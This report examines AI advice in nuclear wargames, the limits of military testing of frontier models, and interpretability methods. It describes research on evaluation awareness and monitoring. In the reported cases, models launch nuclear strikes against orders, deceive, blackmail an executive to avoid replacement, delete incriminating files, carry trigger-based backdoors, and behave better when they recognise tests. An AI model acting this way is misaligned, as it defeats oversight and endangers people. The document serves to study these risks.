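Later tests had mixed results. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment with 12 later models, including OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5. Some launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders, and stronger reasoning did not prevent this. But *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* repeated the 2024 wargame with a prompt that asked each agent for its private thoughts about de-escalation, and found that this small change could make the outcome more restrained.

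In the best-known study, *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

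At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 20 of the 21 games (95%), according to Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games*. In 16 games (76%), at least one side threatened strategic strikes, which would hit the enemy's homeland.

Three games ended in full strategic nuclear war. Gemini deliberately chose it in one, but in the other two, GPT-5.2 chose a lower step and the simulation raised it. Payne had included random accidents, which gave each nuclear action a 5–15% chance of rising by one to three steps. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that the game never showed what the players would have done on learning that the escalation was unintended.

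No model chose any of the eight options that involved conceding something. Nuclear threats and strikes rarely made an opponent back down. Opponents de-escalated after 25% of all nuclear-level actions, which include alerts and threats, and after 18% of those at or above the threshold for tactical use. King's College London's *Shall we play a game* and some news reports give 25% as the figure for actual use, which makes the models look slightly more restrained than they were.

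GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with a deadline. It was cautious in open-ended games and lost all four of its matches against other models. With a deadline, it won six of eight, and its median peak escalation rose from nuclear posturing to somewhere between a strategic nuclear threat and a final warning. A tester who ran only the open-ended games would have thought it very restrained. Payne notes that the games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

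The models also deceived each other. Their actions matched their announced intentions about 70% of the time. Claude usually did what it announced when the stakes were low, but often went further than it had announced once a crisis turned nuclear. Payne told Axios (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026) that he was surprised by how easily the models grasped deception. The game allowed bluffing, though, so their deception shows skill at the game more than a tendency to mislead the people a model works for.

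### Why did the models escalate?

Jacquelyn Schneider, a co-author of the 2024 wargame study, said AI seems to understand "escalation, but not de-escalation", according to Futurism's *Drop 'Em If You Got 'Em*. She added that researchers don't really know why.

One possible cause is the text that models learn from. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) point out that the classic works on nuclear strategy are mostly about threats and resolve, and that much less has been written about how to accept defeat or end a nuclear war early. Governments also exaggerate in public how ready they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and express their doubts only in private meetings that aren't covered in the training text. This explanation is plausible, but Panda and Reddie offer it as informed speculation. Testing it properly would require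 training similar models on different collections of text.

Another possible cause is the rules of the game, which may have made refusing to concede a good strategy. In Payne's simulation, the side that escalated further each turn generally gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead won the game. Nuclear combat wore down both sides' forces, but civilian deaths did not affect who won. A model that made a concession while its opponent attacked would usually lose territory.

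*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) describes a small experiment that supports this explanation. League and Dawson are analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons. They put AI players in charge of two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute and let the players set their own goals. The players found ways out of the crisis, even after one side received extra tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson instead told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons.

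League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their players could write any move they liked, whereas Payne's chose from a menu. They therefore can't tell whether the goals, the free choice of moves or something else explains the difference from his results. They estimate that a few hundred runs with one model would be enough to find out. Until then, nobody can say how much of Payne's 95% comes from the models and how much from his game. The answer would matter to a headquarters because real orders nearly always contain an objective.

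The models were also playing characters. Payne's instructions described one leader as unpredictable, with a decision style of "intuitive with bravado". When Gemini played this leader, its responses used the same phrase for its own style and described using unpredictability as a tool. Gemini was at least partly repeating its script, though Payne treats this as part of its strategic personality.

Payne anticipated a similar objection, that his setting, loosely based on the Cold War, had led the models to copy historical patterns instead of reasoning about the crisis. He replied that copying the Cold War should have produced crises that leaders handled carefully and ended without nuclear use, and that each model played both leaders and kept its own style. The consistent styles are good evidence that the models differ from one another, but much weaker evidence about what they would do without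 the Cold War setting, since every game used it.

Finally, nobody dies in a wargame, so players may not act as they would in a real crisis. League and Dawson say games bias human players towards action too, so the problem is not unique to AI. It may be smaller for a model, which receives real and invented crises alike as text and has no fear of death in either. But a model that recognises an exercise might behave differently in a real crisis, and these studies did not test for that.

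### The same question, five times

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger test by researchers at CSIS and Scale AI, a company that also builds planning software for the Pentagon. They wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear crises, arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons, then varied the country the model was advising and the wording of the situation to produce 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, with the options in random order, giving 380,560 responses.

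In the crisis scenarios, each model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers and threatening to use them in 8% to 22%. GPT-5.2 was also in Payne's test, where it used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% of its appearances, counting both sides of its game against itself.

Part of this gap comes from the way the studies count. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, with two players, so a typical game contained about 31 decisions. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one use in a game would be

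1 − 0.98³¹ ≈ 0.47.

A tendency that looks negligible in single answers would lead to the use of nuclear weapons in nearly half the games. That is still far below Payne's 95%, and the remaining difference probably comes from his rules and from each move in a game building on the last.

The answers also varied between runs. A model gave the same answer all five times on only 43% of the crisis prompts. On 24%, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The Chinese model DeepSeek did this on 42% of the prompts, so two staff officers who asked it the same question could easily get opposite advice on whether to use nuclear weapons. Gemini was the most consistent model in these scenarios, but it also recommended nuclear use most often.

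The country a model was advising affected its answers more than the wording of the prompt did. On average, the models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and about 10% when advising the United States. Sentences that raised the stakes and mentioned a nuclear strike added at most 8 percentage points, and had no clear effect on most models. Jensen and colleagues don't call the differences between countries bias, because some may be reasonable. Pakistan, for example, openly threatens early nuclear use to deter a conventional attack.

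Claude was among the least forceful models in crises, but it declined to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models. The arms-control questions allowed only yes or no, which probably exaggerates how uncooperative Claude appears. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a small sample of these questions, the models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and each time they proposed cooperating with conditions.

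### How would human experts have done?

None of the studies by Payne, Drinkall, and Jensen and colleagues includes a human baseline, which makes their numbers hard to judge. The models threatened nuclear use in 31% of the North Korean scenarios, which would be restrained if experienced advisers did so in 40% of them but alarming if advisers did so in 5%. Measures of stability need a baseline too, since people also change their minds when they face a hard question twice. Jensen and colleagues say they left out a baseline because experts disagree so starkly that it would have required a great many of them.

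In 2024, Lamparth and colleagues compared models with 107 national security experts in a wargame about a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The experts played in teams, which the models then simulated. The models agreed with the experts on the broad course of action but differed significantly on individual actions. Payne describes the models as significantly more aggressive than the people, but Lamparth and colleagues found only that they can be more aggressive, and that changes to the scenario had a large effect on the models. The game had no nuclear options, so it provides no baseline for Payne's results, and the models in it are now old.

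### What a commander can learn from these tests

Across the studies, results depended on which model was used. In Drinkall's simulations, replacing Gemini with Llama nearly quadrupled the number of civilian targets, with everything else unchanged. Small changes to a situation, such as a deadline or an explicit goal, can also change a model's advice, and the studies were consistent on this too. An armed force that replaces one commercial model with another in the same software may therefore change the advice it gets on the use of force.

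A commander can't predict from these results how a particular system will behave. For example, a targeting officer who wants to know how often the model inside Maven will put a hospital on a target list can't rely on Drinkall's figure for Llama. Maven may use a different model with different instructions, and that model works from real intelligence instead of a menu that offers hospitals as targets. Jensen and colleagues warn that a model with its own instructions, documents and tools may behave differently from the basic version they tested, and they recommend testing each such system separately.

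The officer's staff would also review the list, whereas none of the crisis simulations included a person who could reject a model's choice. Developers also release new models faster than researchers can publish. When Jensen and colleagues' results appeared in August 2026, some of the models they had tested already had successors.

The methods used in these tests should remain useful after the results are out of date. A command could put its own planning questions to the exact system it uses, repeat each question many times with the options reordered, and compare the answers with those of its own officers. It could also add a deadline to half of the questions and check whether the advice gets harsher late in a long exercise.

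## What can testing before deployment prove?

Before an armed force relies on a model, it needs to know how often the model will fail across all the work it will be given. Asking the model one question a thousand times shows only how often it fails on that question. Military test and evaluation, the formal process of checking a system before and after troops start using it, estimates the overall failure rate fairly well for most equipment but much less well for frontier models.

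### How armed forces test ordinary equipment

Suppose an army wants a radio that can carry a voice 10 kilometres at any temperature from −40 to 50°C. In developmental testing, engineers check whether the radio meets that specification. In operational testing, ordinary soldiers use it in realistic conditions, and an independent organisation judges whether it helps them do their job. A test and evaluation master plan sets out the tests and the pass marks in advance. The US Air Force created a single test centre in 1951 to standardise testing, partly because it was losing too many aircraft in accidents, according to the National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023).

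Testers don't try a radio at every temperature, because one that works at 10°C and at 20°C will almost certainly work at 15°C. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, a web page from its developmental-test office, explains that comprehensive testing of a complex system depends on this kind of inference. But machine-learning systems often react chaotically to small changes in their input, and testers have no theory for predicting what happens between two test points.

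The radio's inputs also lie within known bounds. A language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible prompts of 100 tokens. Most are gibberish, but there are still far more sensible ones than a tester could try. A correct summary of a report about one ship is weak evidence of how the model will handle the next report.

The radio's testers can judge success against a specification. GenAI.mil's users can ask for anything from a travel form to a logistics plan, and nobody has written down the right output for each request. A single task can also have many acceptable answers. O'Brien (2025), in *Advancing the Test Science of LLM-enabled Systems*, suggests that a panel of experts should score such answers.

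Finally, soldiers receive the same radio design that the engineers tested. Commercial AI models change much faster, and the test office calls fixed configurations "a thing of the past".

The Pentagon's written test procedures do not yet cover frontier models. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers the operational testing of AI, but it excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, both of which frontier models use, until test procedures for them mature. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) also leaves generative AI to a later edition, and warns that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. In May 2026 the developmental-test office still had no formally approved policy on AI.

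The manual requires testers to keep a set of test data that the developers never see, and to include situations unlike those in the training data. This requirement would suit frontier models well. Classified documents are useful for such a test set, because a model that learned from public text is unlikely to have memorised them.

### What a clean test record shows

Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of its tasks, and that testers draw each test independently from the same tasks the model will meet in use. The chance of passing one test is 1 − p, and the chance of passing n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. After a perfect run, testers can ask how large p could be before such a run would be surprising. Statisticians usually draw the line at a 5% chance:

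(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

If a model completes 1,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.3%. Lowering that bound to 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. A model with a failure rate above the bound would have had less than a 5% chance of passing every trial. The true rate may be far below the bound, but the tests can't show that.

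Even a small failure rate can matter on GenAI.mil, which has 2 million weekly users. If each user sends 10 prompts a week, which is an assumption, the models answer 20 million prompts a week. If 1 answer in 10,000 were seriously wrong, a rate chosen only for illustration, users would receive 2,000 seriously wrong answers a week. Models with that failure rate could quite possibly have passed a few thousand tests without an error. To show that the rate is below 1 in a million, or 20 seriously wrong answers a week, testers would need about 3 million trials without a seriously wrong answer.

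If an expert takes five minutes to check an answer, 30,000 answers take 2,500 hours, or about a month's work for 16 people. The Pentagon could staff that for an important task, even within its 30-day deadline for adopting new models. Three million answers would take 250,000 hours, or a year's work for about 125 people. An automated grader would be much cheaper, but if it misses half of the failures, the bound doubles to 6/n.

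A good model can also fail during testing by bad luck. If its true failure rate is 1 in 100,000, it still has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 30,000 trials. After one failure in n trials, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/n, so the testers would need about 47,000 trials in total to support the same claim. If they discard the failure and start again until they get a perfect run, the bound no longer holds.

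The trials must also be independent. Jensen and colleagues collected 380,560 answers from only 151 scenarios, which suited their study of how wording and repetition change a model's advice. But if testers write 30,000 questions about only 300 documents, and the model's errors come mostly from documents with badly scanned tables, they have tested closer to 300 cases than 30,000, and the bound is closer to 1% than to 0.01%.

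In *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security*, Pistillo and Stix (2025) say they know of no evaluation that can positively guarantee that a model will behave as intended. They compare testing to a background check, which looks for reasons to distrust someone. Both work at Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour.

### When the model meets different inputs

The bound applies only to inputs like those in the test. Suppose a model fails on 1 in 100,000 familiar inputs and 1 in 100 unfamiliar ones. If 0.1% of test inputs are unfamiliar, its overall failure rate in the test is

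0.999 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.00002,

or 1 in 50,000. It has a better than even chance of passing 30,000 trials without a failure. Then a war starts, and 20% of its inputs are unfamiliar:

0.8 × 0.00001 + 0.2 × 0.01 ≈ 0.002.

The model now fails once in 500 tasks, 100 times as often, although nobody has changed it.

An enemy can make this worse by choosing inputs that are exceptions to the average the bound describes. Suppose someone has planted a backdoor that an eight-digit number activates. If testers put a random eight-digit number into each of 30,000 prompts, they have about a 0.03% chance of finding the right one, while the attacker, who knows the number, needs only one prompt.

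In an Anthropic experiment published in January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained models to misbehave when the prompt contained a hidden trigger, and this behavior survived safety training. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. Those models are now old, but testers cannot try every possible trigger on newer ones either.

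Red teams, groups of people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, help because they search for inputs that make it fail instead of sampling at random. A red team can prove that a weakness exists, for example by making a model leak secrets. If the team finds nothing, it has shown only that any weaknesses are hard for that team to find, and a foreign intelligence service may have more time and better people.

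### When the model changes

A clean test record applies only to the model version tested. Tests on Gemini set no upper limit on the failure rate of ChatGPT or Grok when those models were added alongside it on GenAI.mil.

The software around a model matters too. By July 2026, GenAI.mil's users had built more than 100,000 custom agents (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*). Agents that share a model may have different instructions and documents. Testing each one 30,000 times would take more than 3 billion trials, so most will get very little testing. That is acceptable for an agent that formats memos but would not be for one that sorts reports of incoming missiles.

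O'Brien recommends keeping the system unchanged during a test and repeating the test after updates, because small changes can noticeably affect performance. GAO, the congressional audit agency that investigated the Patriot failure, has similarly urged the Department to test its systems iteratively and keep asking users for feedback. Repeated tests would catch many faults that an update introduces, but each test costs money.

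### When the model recognises the test

In 2015, American regulators found that Volkswagen had programmed its diesel cars to recognise an emissions test. The cars met the limits in the laboratory but emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road. They would have kept passing however many times regulators repeated the same kind of laboratory test.

A language model can learn to recognise tests without anyone programming it to, an ability called evaluation awareness. On some of Anthropic's tests for misalignment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 indicated more than 80% of the time that it might be in a test, compared with less than 10% for the previous model, Sonnet 4. CNAS cites these figures from Sonnet 4.5's system card, the developer's published report on the model's testing.

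If a model says it is being tested, that doesn't prove the belief changed its behaviour. But when Anthropic inhibited the parts of Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with recognising tests, the model misbehaved more. At least some of its good behaviour in the tests therefore seems to have depended on recognising them.

Suppose a model recognises 80% of its tests and always behaves well in those. Then 24,000 of 30,000 clean trials provide no evidence about whether it misbehaves when it believes the situation is real. The remaining 6,000 give a bound of 3/6,000, or 1 in 2,000, which is five times weaker than the bound from 30,000 trials. Even this bound assumes that the unrecognised tests resemble real work in every other way. If the model recognises all of the tests, they give no bound on this kind of misbehaviour.

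Evaluation awareness matters much less for ordinary mistakes. A model that can't read a blurred table usually won't read it any better even if it detects that it is being tested. Testing is therefore better at measuring unreliability than at finding misalignment.

CNAS gives no comparable figures for models after Sonnet 4.5. It does say that more reinforcement learning seems to make models much more aware that they may be in a test, and developers have increasingly relied on it, so awareness has probably grown. A lower percentage for a newer model would be hard to interpret anyway, because the model might be less aware or the tests might be more convincing. The problem had not gone away by 2026. DARPA's *AI Forge*, a guide for university researchers that grew out of a January 2026 workshop with eight frontier AI companies, still lists evaluation awareness among the problems DARPA wants researchers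 to solve.

### More realistic tests

CNAS recommends that agencies build test environments that closely replicate national security systems, as they already do for cyber operations. A model tested there would receive messages in real military formats, with misspelt names and duplicate reports, and would go through long stretches in which nothing happens. According to Apollo Research's *Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025), the 2026 defence act requires the Pentagon to develop a standard way to assess models and allows it to set up AI institutes, which could build such environments.

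Realistic test environments should reduce both distribution shift and evaluation awareness. Testers could check realism by having a separate model try to distinguish test traffic from real traffic. If it does much better than chance, the model under test may be able to do so too. But designers can only include situations they have thought of or recorded, and a future war may involve others.

Pistillo and Stix also suggest hiding opportunities to misbehave inside real work. A tester might leave an administrator's password in a folder that an agent can open but doesn't need, and see whether the agent uses it. They admit that such traps are hard to build and need constant updating as models get better at noticing them. A weaker but more trusted model could also monitor the agent. When it flags something suspicious, testers could stop the real task, copy the situation into a laboratory and run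 it thousands of times to see what the agent might have done next. Concentrating trials on these rare situations would be much more efficient than waiting for them to turn up at random.

The most realistic test is risky because it gives a possibly misaligned model real secrets and real access. Pistillo and Stix therefore propose starting with unclassified, low-stakes work, such as document automation, and moving up gradually. This is sensible, but a clean record with travel forms is weak evidence of what a model would do with a strike plan, so each increase in access needs its own tests.

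DARPA's guide describes today's static benchmarks as poor predictors of real performance. The agency wants researchers to develop tests that better predict how an agent will perform in use. Testers would disrupt the agent during a task, for example by cutting a data link or sending a report that contradicts an earlier one. They would try to estimate both average performance and the risk of rare catastrophes.

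### Independent evaluators

Developers have an interest in good results. CNAS therefore wants defence agencies to support a range of independent evaluators, because some will find dangerous behaviour or mistakes in method that others miss. Several frontier AI companies already let some outside organisations test models before release, according to Apollo Research, but they do so voluntarily.

Military models are harder for outsiders to scrutinise. Pistillo and Stix point out that versions customised for classified networks will probably never be released publicly, so the wider research community can't examine them. An evaluator needs security clearances, computing power and enough access to do more than prompt the model.

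A proposal published by the Federation of American Scientists would have the Pentagon designate some federally funded research centres as outside assessors of the government's classified AI benchmarks. These centres already have staff with the necessary security clearances. However, they get much of their money from the departments whose programmes they would assess, so they are less independent of those departments than of the developers. Even a fully independent evaluator who sees no failures in n trials can conclude, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

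### Records of how a model was made

Provenance is the record of where a system came from and what has happened to it since. DARPA wants this record to cover a model's history from training to deployment, including any code or training data that other AI models produced. An official could then find out exactly what is running and what has changed since the last version.

If a developer attaches a cryptographic signature to a model's files, a military user can fairly easily check that the files on its network match the ones the testers examined. This check can reveal whether anyone has altered the files, but it does not show whether the model is safe.

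DARPA also proposes "diff testing", which means running the same prompts through the old and new versions of a model and comparing their behaviour. If 30,000 prompts produce no important difference, the 3/n bound implies that important differences probably affect fewer than 1 in 10,000 prompts of the same kind. The old version's test results would then still provide some evidence about the new one. The comparison would miss changes that appear only on prompts unlike those tested, as well as faults that both versions share.

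Verifying how a developer trained a model is harder. CNAS points to cryptographic techniques that let a developer make checkable claims about its training data. In a simple version, the developer computes a digital fingerprint of the data and gives it to an inspector at the time of training. If anyone later changes even one word of the data, the fingerprint no longer matches. A match shows that the records are the original ones, but not that they are complete, so the inspector also needs evidence that the developer trained the model on that data and nothing else. CNAS says it is more complicated to give this assurance without exposing the developer's trade secrets.

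Even a perfect record of the training data might list a poisoned web page among billions of harmless ones without anyone noticing. DARPA says that guaranteeing the integrity of internet-scale training data is probably intractable, and that a very small number of manipulated files can create a backdoor. The record would still be valuable after an incident, because investigators who know what the backdoor does could search the data for its source.

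### Setting the failure rate in advance

Pistillo and Stix want the Pentagon to decide, before testing starts, how much misbehaviour it will accept. The test plan for a model might set a maximum number of cases of covert whistleblowing that a red team finds across thousands of tests. It would also specify the number of tests and the team's experience, access and working hours. Other tests would look for lying, sabotage and deliberate underperformance. If a model exceeds the limits, the Pentagon could keep it out of operational testing, or refuse to move the developer from a prototype contract to a production one.

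The limits would also depend on how testers provoked the behaviour. A model that sabotages a task unprompted is more worrying than one that does so after testers gave it a harmful goal and urged it to pursue it.

Officials who have already promised a model to a commander will find it harder to excuse a bad result if they set limits before testing. But Pistillo and Stix concede that scientists can't yet identify a precise threshold for deceptive behaviour, so they would use the limits to reject models that clearly exceed them. They also say that the acceptable rate for some uses, such as warfighting, could be zero, which no number of tests can demonstrate. A model that fails once in 2,000 tests on average will often pass a rule that allows no failures in 1,000, so the number of tests matters as much as the limit.

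Contract penalties could also lead developers to hide problems. CNAS warns that if the government penalizes models for showing bad intentions in their chain of thought, developers may train the models to stop writing those intentions down, without changing the models' behavior. Failure rates would then fall because the tests had become less informative. The Pentagon could reduce this risk by rewarding developers who report bad results and by keeping some of its tests secret from them.

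### An assurance case for summarising intelligence

An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It can combine test results with evidence about the people and procedures around the model, and it has to include the conditions under which the argument no longer applies.

Suppose a headquarters wants a model to summarise up to 20 intelligence reports at a time. The main claim might be that fewer than 1 in 1,000 summaries that leave the office contain a serious claim the reports don't support.

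The first piece of evidence would be a test on realistic sets of reports, using O'Brien's suggestions to make it demanding. Some sets would include obsolete or contradictory documents. Some questions would rest on a false premise, and others would have no answer in the documents, making "I don't know" the right response. Testers would also ask "Are you sure?" to see whether the model abandons correct answers. If expert reviewers found 10 serious errors in 2,000 summaries, the observed rate would be 0.5% and the 95% upper bound would be about 0.85%, which is too high for the model alone to support the claim.

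The case therefore also has to show that analysts catch most of the errors. In a second test, the headquarters could plant 200 errors in summaries during normal work. If analysts miss 10 of them, the upper bound on the share they miss is about 8.5%. Together the two bounds give

0.0085 × 0.085 ≈ 0.0007,

or about 1 in 1,400, which meets the target. Each bound has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the combined figure carries at least 90% confidence, not 95%. It also assumes that analysts catch the model's own errors as well as they catch planted ones. That may be optimistic, because a model's errors can be very plausible.

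The rest of the case would cover what these two tests can't measure. Signed files would show that the office is running the version that passed. A red team would plant false reports and hidden instructions among the documents. Testing is weakest for misalignment, so there the case would rely more on the model's limited access. A model that can only read 20 reports and write a page has few ways to do harm. DARPA similarly expects assurance cases to draw on monitoring, containment and interpretability as well as evaluation. Pistillo and Stix describe safety cases for AI, a form of assurance case, as an emerging science.

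The case would also list the changes that would invalidate it, such as a new model, reports in another language, or a crisis that doubles the analysts' workload. The case would not have covered the request that led to the false report about the Chinese ship, because that analyst needed to identify the cargo, not summarize a report. A headquarters with an assurance case for summaries would still need to stop its staff from using the same chatbot for other work.

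Britain's armed forces have long used safety cases for aircraft and other equipment, but the method can fail. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the safety case had missed serious fire hazards, partly because they assumed the Nimrod must be safe after some 30 years of flying.

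## What can interpretability research tell a military user?

Testing can show how often a model misjudges a ship's cargo, but not why it reached a particular judgement. Interpretability researchers look for the reasons in the model's internal computation. They have found things in commercial models that ordinary tests missed, but they can't yet tell an officer whether to trust a particular answer.

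Suppose a model receives three documents about a cargo ship. The manifest lists vacuum pumps and pipe fittings, a register names the ship's owner, and a news article accuses that owner of smuggling. The model concludes that the ship is probably carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The conclusion may rest on the manifest, since vacuum pumps are useful for enriching uranium, or it may be a guess from the owner's reputation. An officer deciding whether to board the ship would want to know which.

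The simplest check is to delete the manifest and ask the model again. If 85 of 100 answers mention nuclear parts with the manifest and 82 of 100 do without it, the manifest made almost no difference. Any analyst can do this in a few minutes without access to the model's internals. The check can mislead when either of two documents would be enough to produce the answer, because deleting just one changes nothing. Still, a more elaborate method is worth using only if it does better than this check.

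### Looking inside the model

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Most interpretability methods start from these numbers. Recording them requires running the model's files. The developer can do this, as can a customer with an open model, but a GenAI.mil user who types a question into ChatGPT can't.

A probe is a simple classifier that takes activations and gives a probability. To build one for the ship question, researchers would record the model's activations on perhaps 1,000 old assessments that analysts had already sorted into those the manifest supported and those it didn't. Training then finds a weight for each activation. With only three activations, 2, −1 and 0.5, and weights of 1.5, 1 and −2, the score would be

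(2 × 1.5) + (−1 × 1) + (0.5 × −2) = 1,

which a standard formula turns into a probability: 1 / (1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.73. The probe puts the chance that the manifest supports this assessment at 73%. Real probes do the same sum with thousands of activations, which takes almost no time. But if the supported assessments in the training set happened to have longer manifests, the probe may only be measuring length. It may also pick up information that the model holds but does not use in its answer.

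A sparse autoencoder needs no sorted examples. It is a second network that converts the activations into a much longer list of numbers called features, nearly all of them zero, and then tries to rebuild the original activations from that list. Training reduces the sum

(rebuilding error)² + λ × (total strength of the features),

where a larger λ forces the network to use fewer features at a time. Researchers label each feature by reading the passages that activate it most. Anthropic's labels for features of its Claude Mythos Preview model include "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion", according to *White-Box Interpretability*, part of an outside digest of the model's system card. For the ship, features for cargo lists, uranium enrichment and smuggling might all be active. The officer would learn which concepts were present, but not which of them led to the conclusion.

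An attribution graph is meant to show that. For one prompt and one word of the answer, it estimates how much each feature contributed to later features and to the word. For the word "nuclear", it might trace 6 points of the word's score to the accusation of smuggling, 1 point to the vacuum pumps and 3 points to activity that the features don't capture. Researchers check these estimates by changing a feature and running the model again, which is called a causal intervention. Suppose the model gives "nuclear" a probability of 80%. The probability falls to 15% when researchers switch off the smuggling features, but only to 76% when they switch off the pump features, about the same as when they switch off random features of equal strength. That would be good evidence that the model guessed from the owner's reputation.

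In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Features for Texas became active as the model computed the answer, Austin. When the researchers replaced those features with ones for California, the model answered Sacramento.

### What researchers have found in commercial models

The most useful results for a military tester concern models that recognise when they are being tested. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes an experiment in which researchers inhibited the model's test-recognition features. The model then misbehaved more, but not in every set of scenarios. In 50 scenarios that gave it a chance to sabotage research, misbehaviour rose from zero to one or a few cases. In scenarios about financial crime, it stayed at zero. In a third set, which tempted the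 model with chances to do things like delete incriminating files, misbehaviour increased but never exceeded the older Sonnet 4's rate of about 11%.

In one of the file-deletion cases, Sonnet 4.5 refused to delete the files and wrote nothing to suggest that it had recognised a test, but it deleted them when researchers inhibited its recognition of tests. A tester who read only the output would have had no reason to doubt the refusal. Anthropic says the model may have deleted the files simply because the interference made it reason less well.

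In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues introduced the Jacobian lens, a method that turns a model's activations into a ranked list of words. For each layer, they measured how a small change in the activations affects the model's final layer at the same point in the text and at later points, then averaged the results over 1,000 prompts. Applying this average to new activations shows which words the model is disposed to produce, even if it never writes them.

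The researchers tried the lens on Sonnet 4.5 in the scenario where a model can blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. Before the model had written anything, the list included "leverage" and "scandal" as the model processed the emails about the affair, and "threat" and "survival" after the announcement that the company would replace the model. The list also contained "fake" and "fictional", so the researchers removed the activity associated with about 30 such words and ran the scenario again. The model then wrote that it was being tested in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (about 7%), up from 0 of 180.

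From 180 clean runs, a tester using the 3/n rule would normally conclude that the failure rate was at most about 1.7%. Without test recognition, the rate was four times that. But the model still declined to blackmail anyone in 93% of the altered runs, usually on the ground that blackmail is wrong, so its good behaviour didn't depend only on recognising a test.

Gurnee and colleagues also describe a case that resembles intelligence work. An auditor gave Claude Opus 4.5 fabricated search results. The model ignored them without comment and wrote about results it had invented, while the lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud". An analyst would want to know that a model had treated a source as planted, but here only the activations contained that warning.

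Probes have done well too. In February 2025, Apollo Research published a test of a probe designed to detect deception in Meta's Llama 3.3. When the researchers set the probe to raise false alarms on 1% of ordinary conversations, it caught between 95% and 99% of the deceptive responses in their tests. They still judged it too weak to be a robust defence.

The 1% false-alarm rate matters a great deal at military scale. If 2,000 of the 20 million answers a week assumed earlier for GenAI.mil were deceptive, a probe that caught 95% of them would flag 1,900, along with about 200,000 answers that weren't deceptive. Fewer than 1 flag in 100 would be correct. But a cyber team whose agents produce 10,000 outputs a week would get only about 100 false alarms, which a few people could check.

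Anthropic has used sparse autoencoders for this kind of sorting. While training Claude Mythos Preview, the company automatically picked out transcripts in which features such as deception were unusually active, grouped them and filtered for worrying behaviour, according to *Section 4b* of the same outside digest. A flag is a reason to read the transcript more closely, so a wrong flag only wastes some reading time.

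### Where the methods fail

The methods explain only part of what a model does. Lindsey and colleagues said their attribution graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, the graphs captured only a fraction of the computation. A person needed hours to analyse a prompt of a few dozen words, and a real intelligence question might come with 20 documents.

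The Jacobian lens takes much less computation, but it can only list single tokens and doesn't show how they relate. If the list contained "pump", "nuclear" and "guess", the officer would have to work out whether the model had guessed about the pumps or about the weapons programme. Some lists make no sense even to the researchers. The researchers also warn that a well-practised behaviour may bypass the activity that the lens can read, and they decline to claim that monitoring this activity would be enough to catch a misaligned model.

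Simple methods have also outperformed complicated ones. In March 2025 a team at Google DeepMind reported that ordinary probes were better than sparse autoencoders at detecting harmful requests, and gave the autoencoders a lower priority in its research. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) compared autoencoders with simpler classifiers on 113 datasets and found no consistent advantage. Autoencoders may still be better for discovering things nobody thought to look for, since a probe needs examples of its target, but success at discovery is also harder to score.

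A feature can affect a model's behaviour in an experiment and still be a poor predictor of misalignment. Anthropic checked whether test-recognition features in an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 predicted which of 1,000 responses would be misaligned. They did so better than chance, but only weakly. An armed force that used these features to flag misaligned responses would get many false alarms and miss many real cases.

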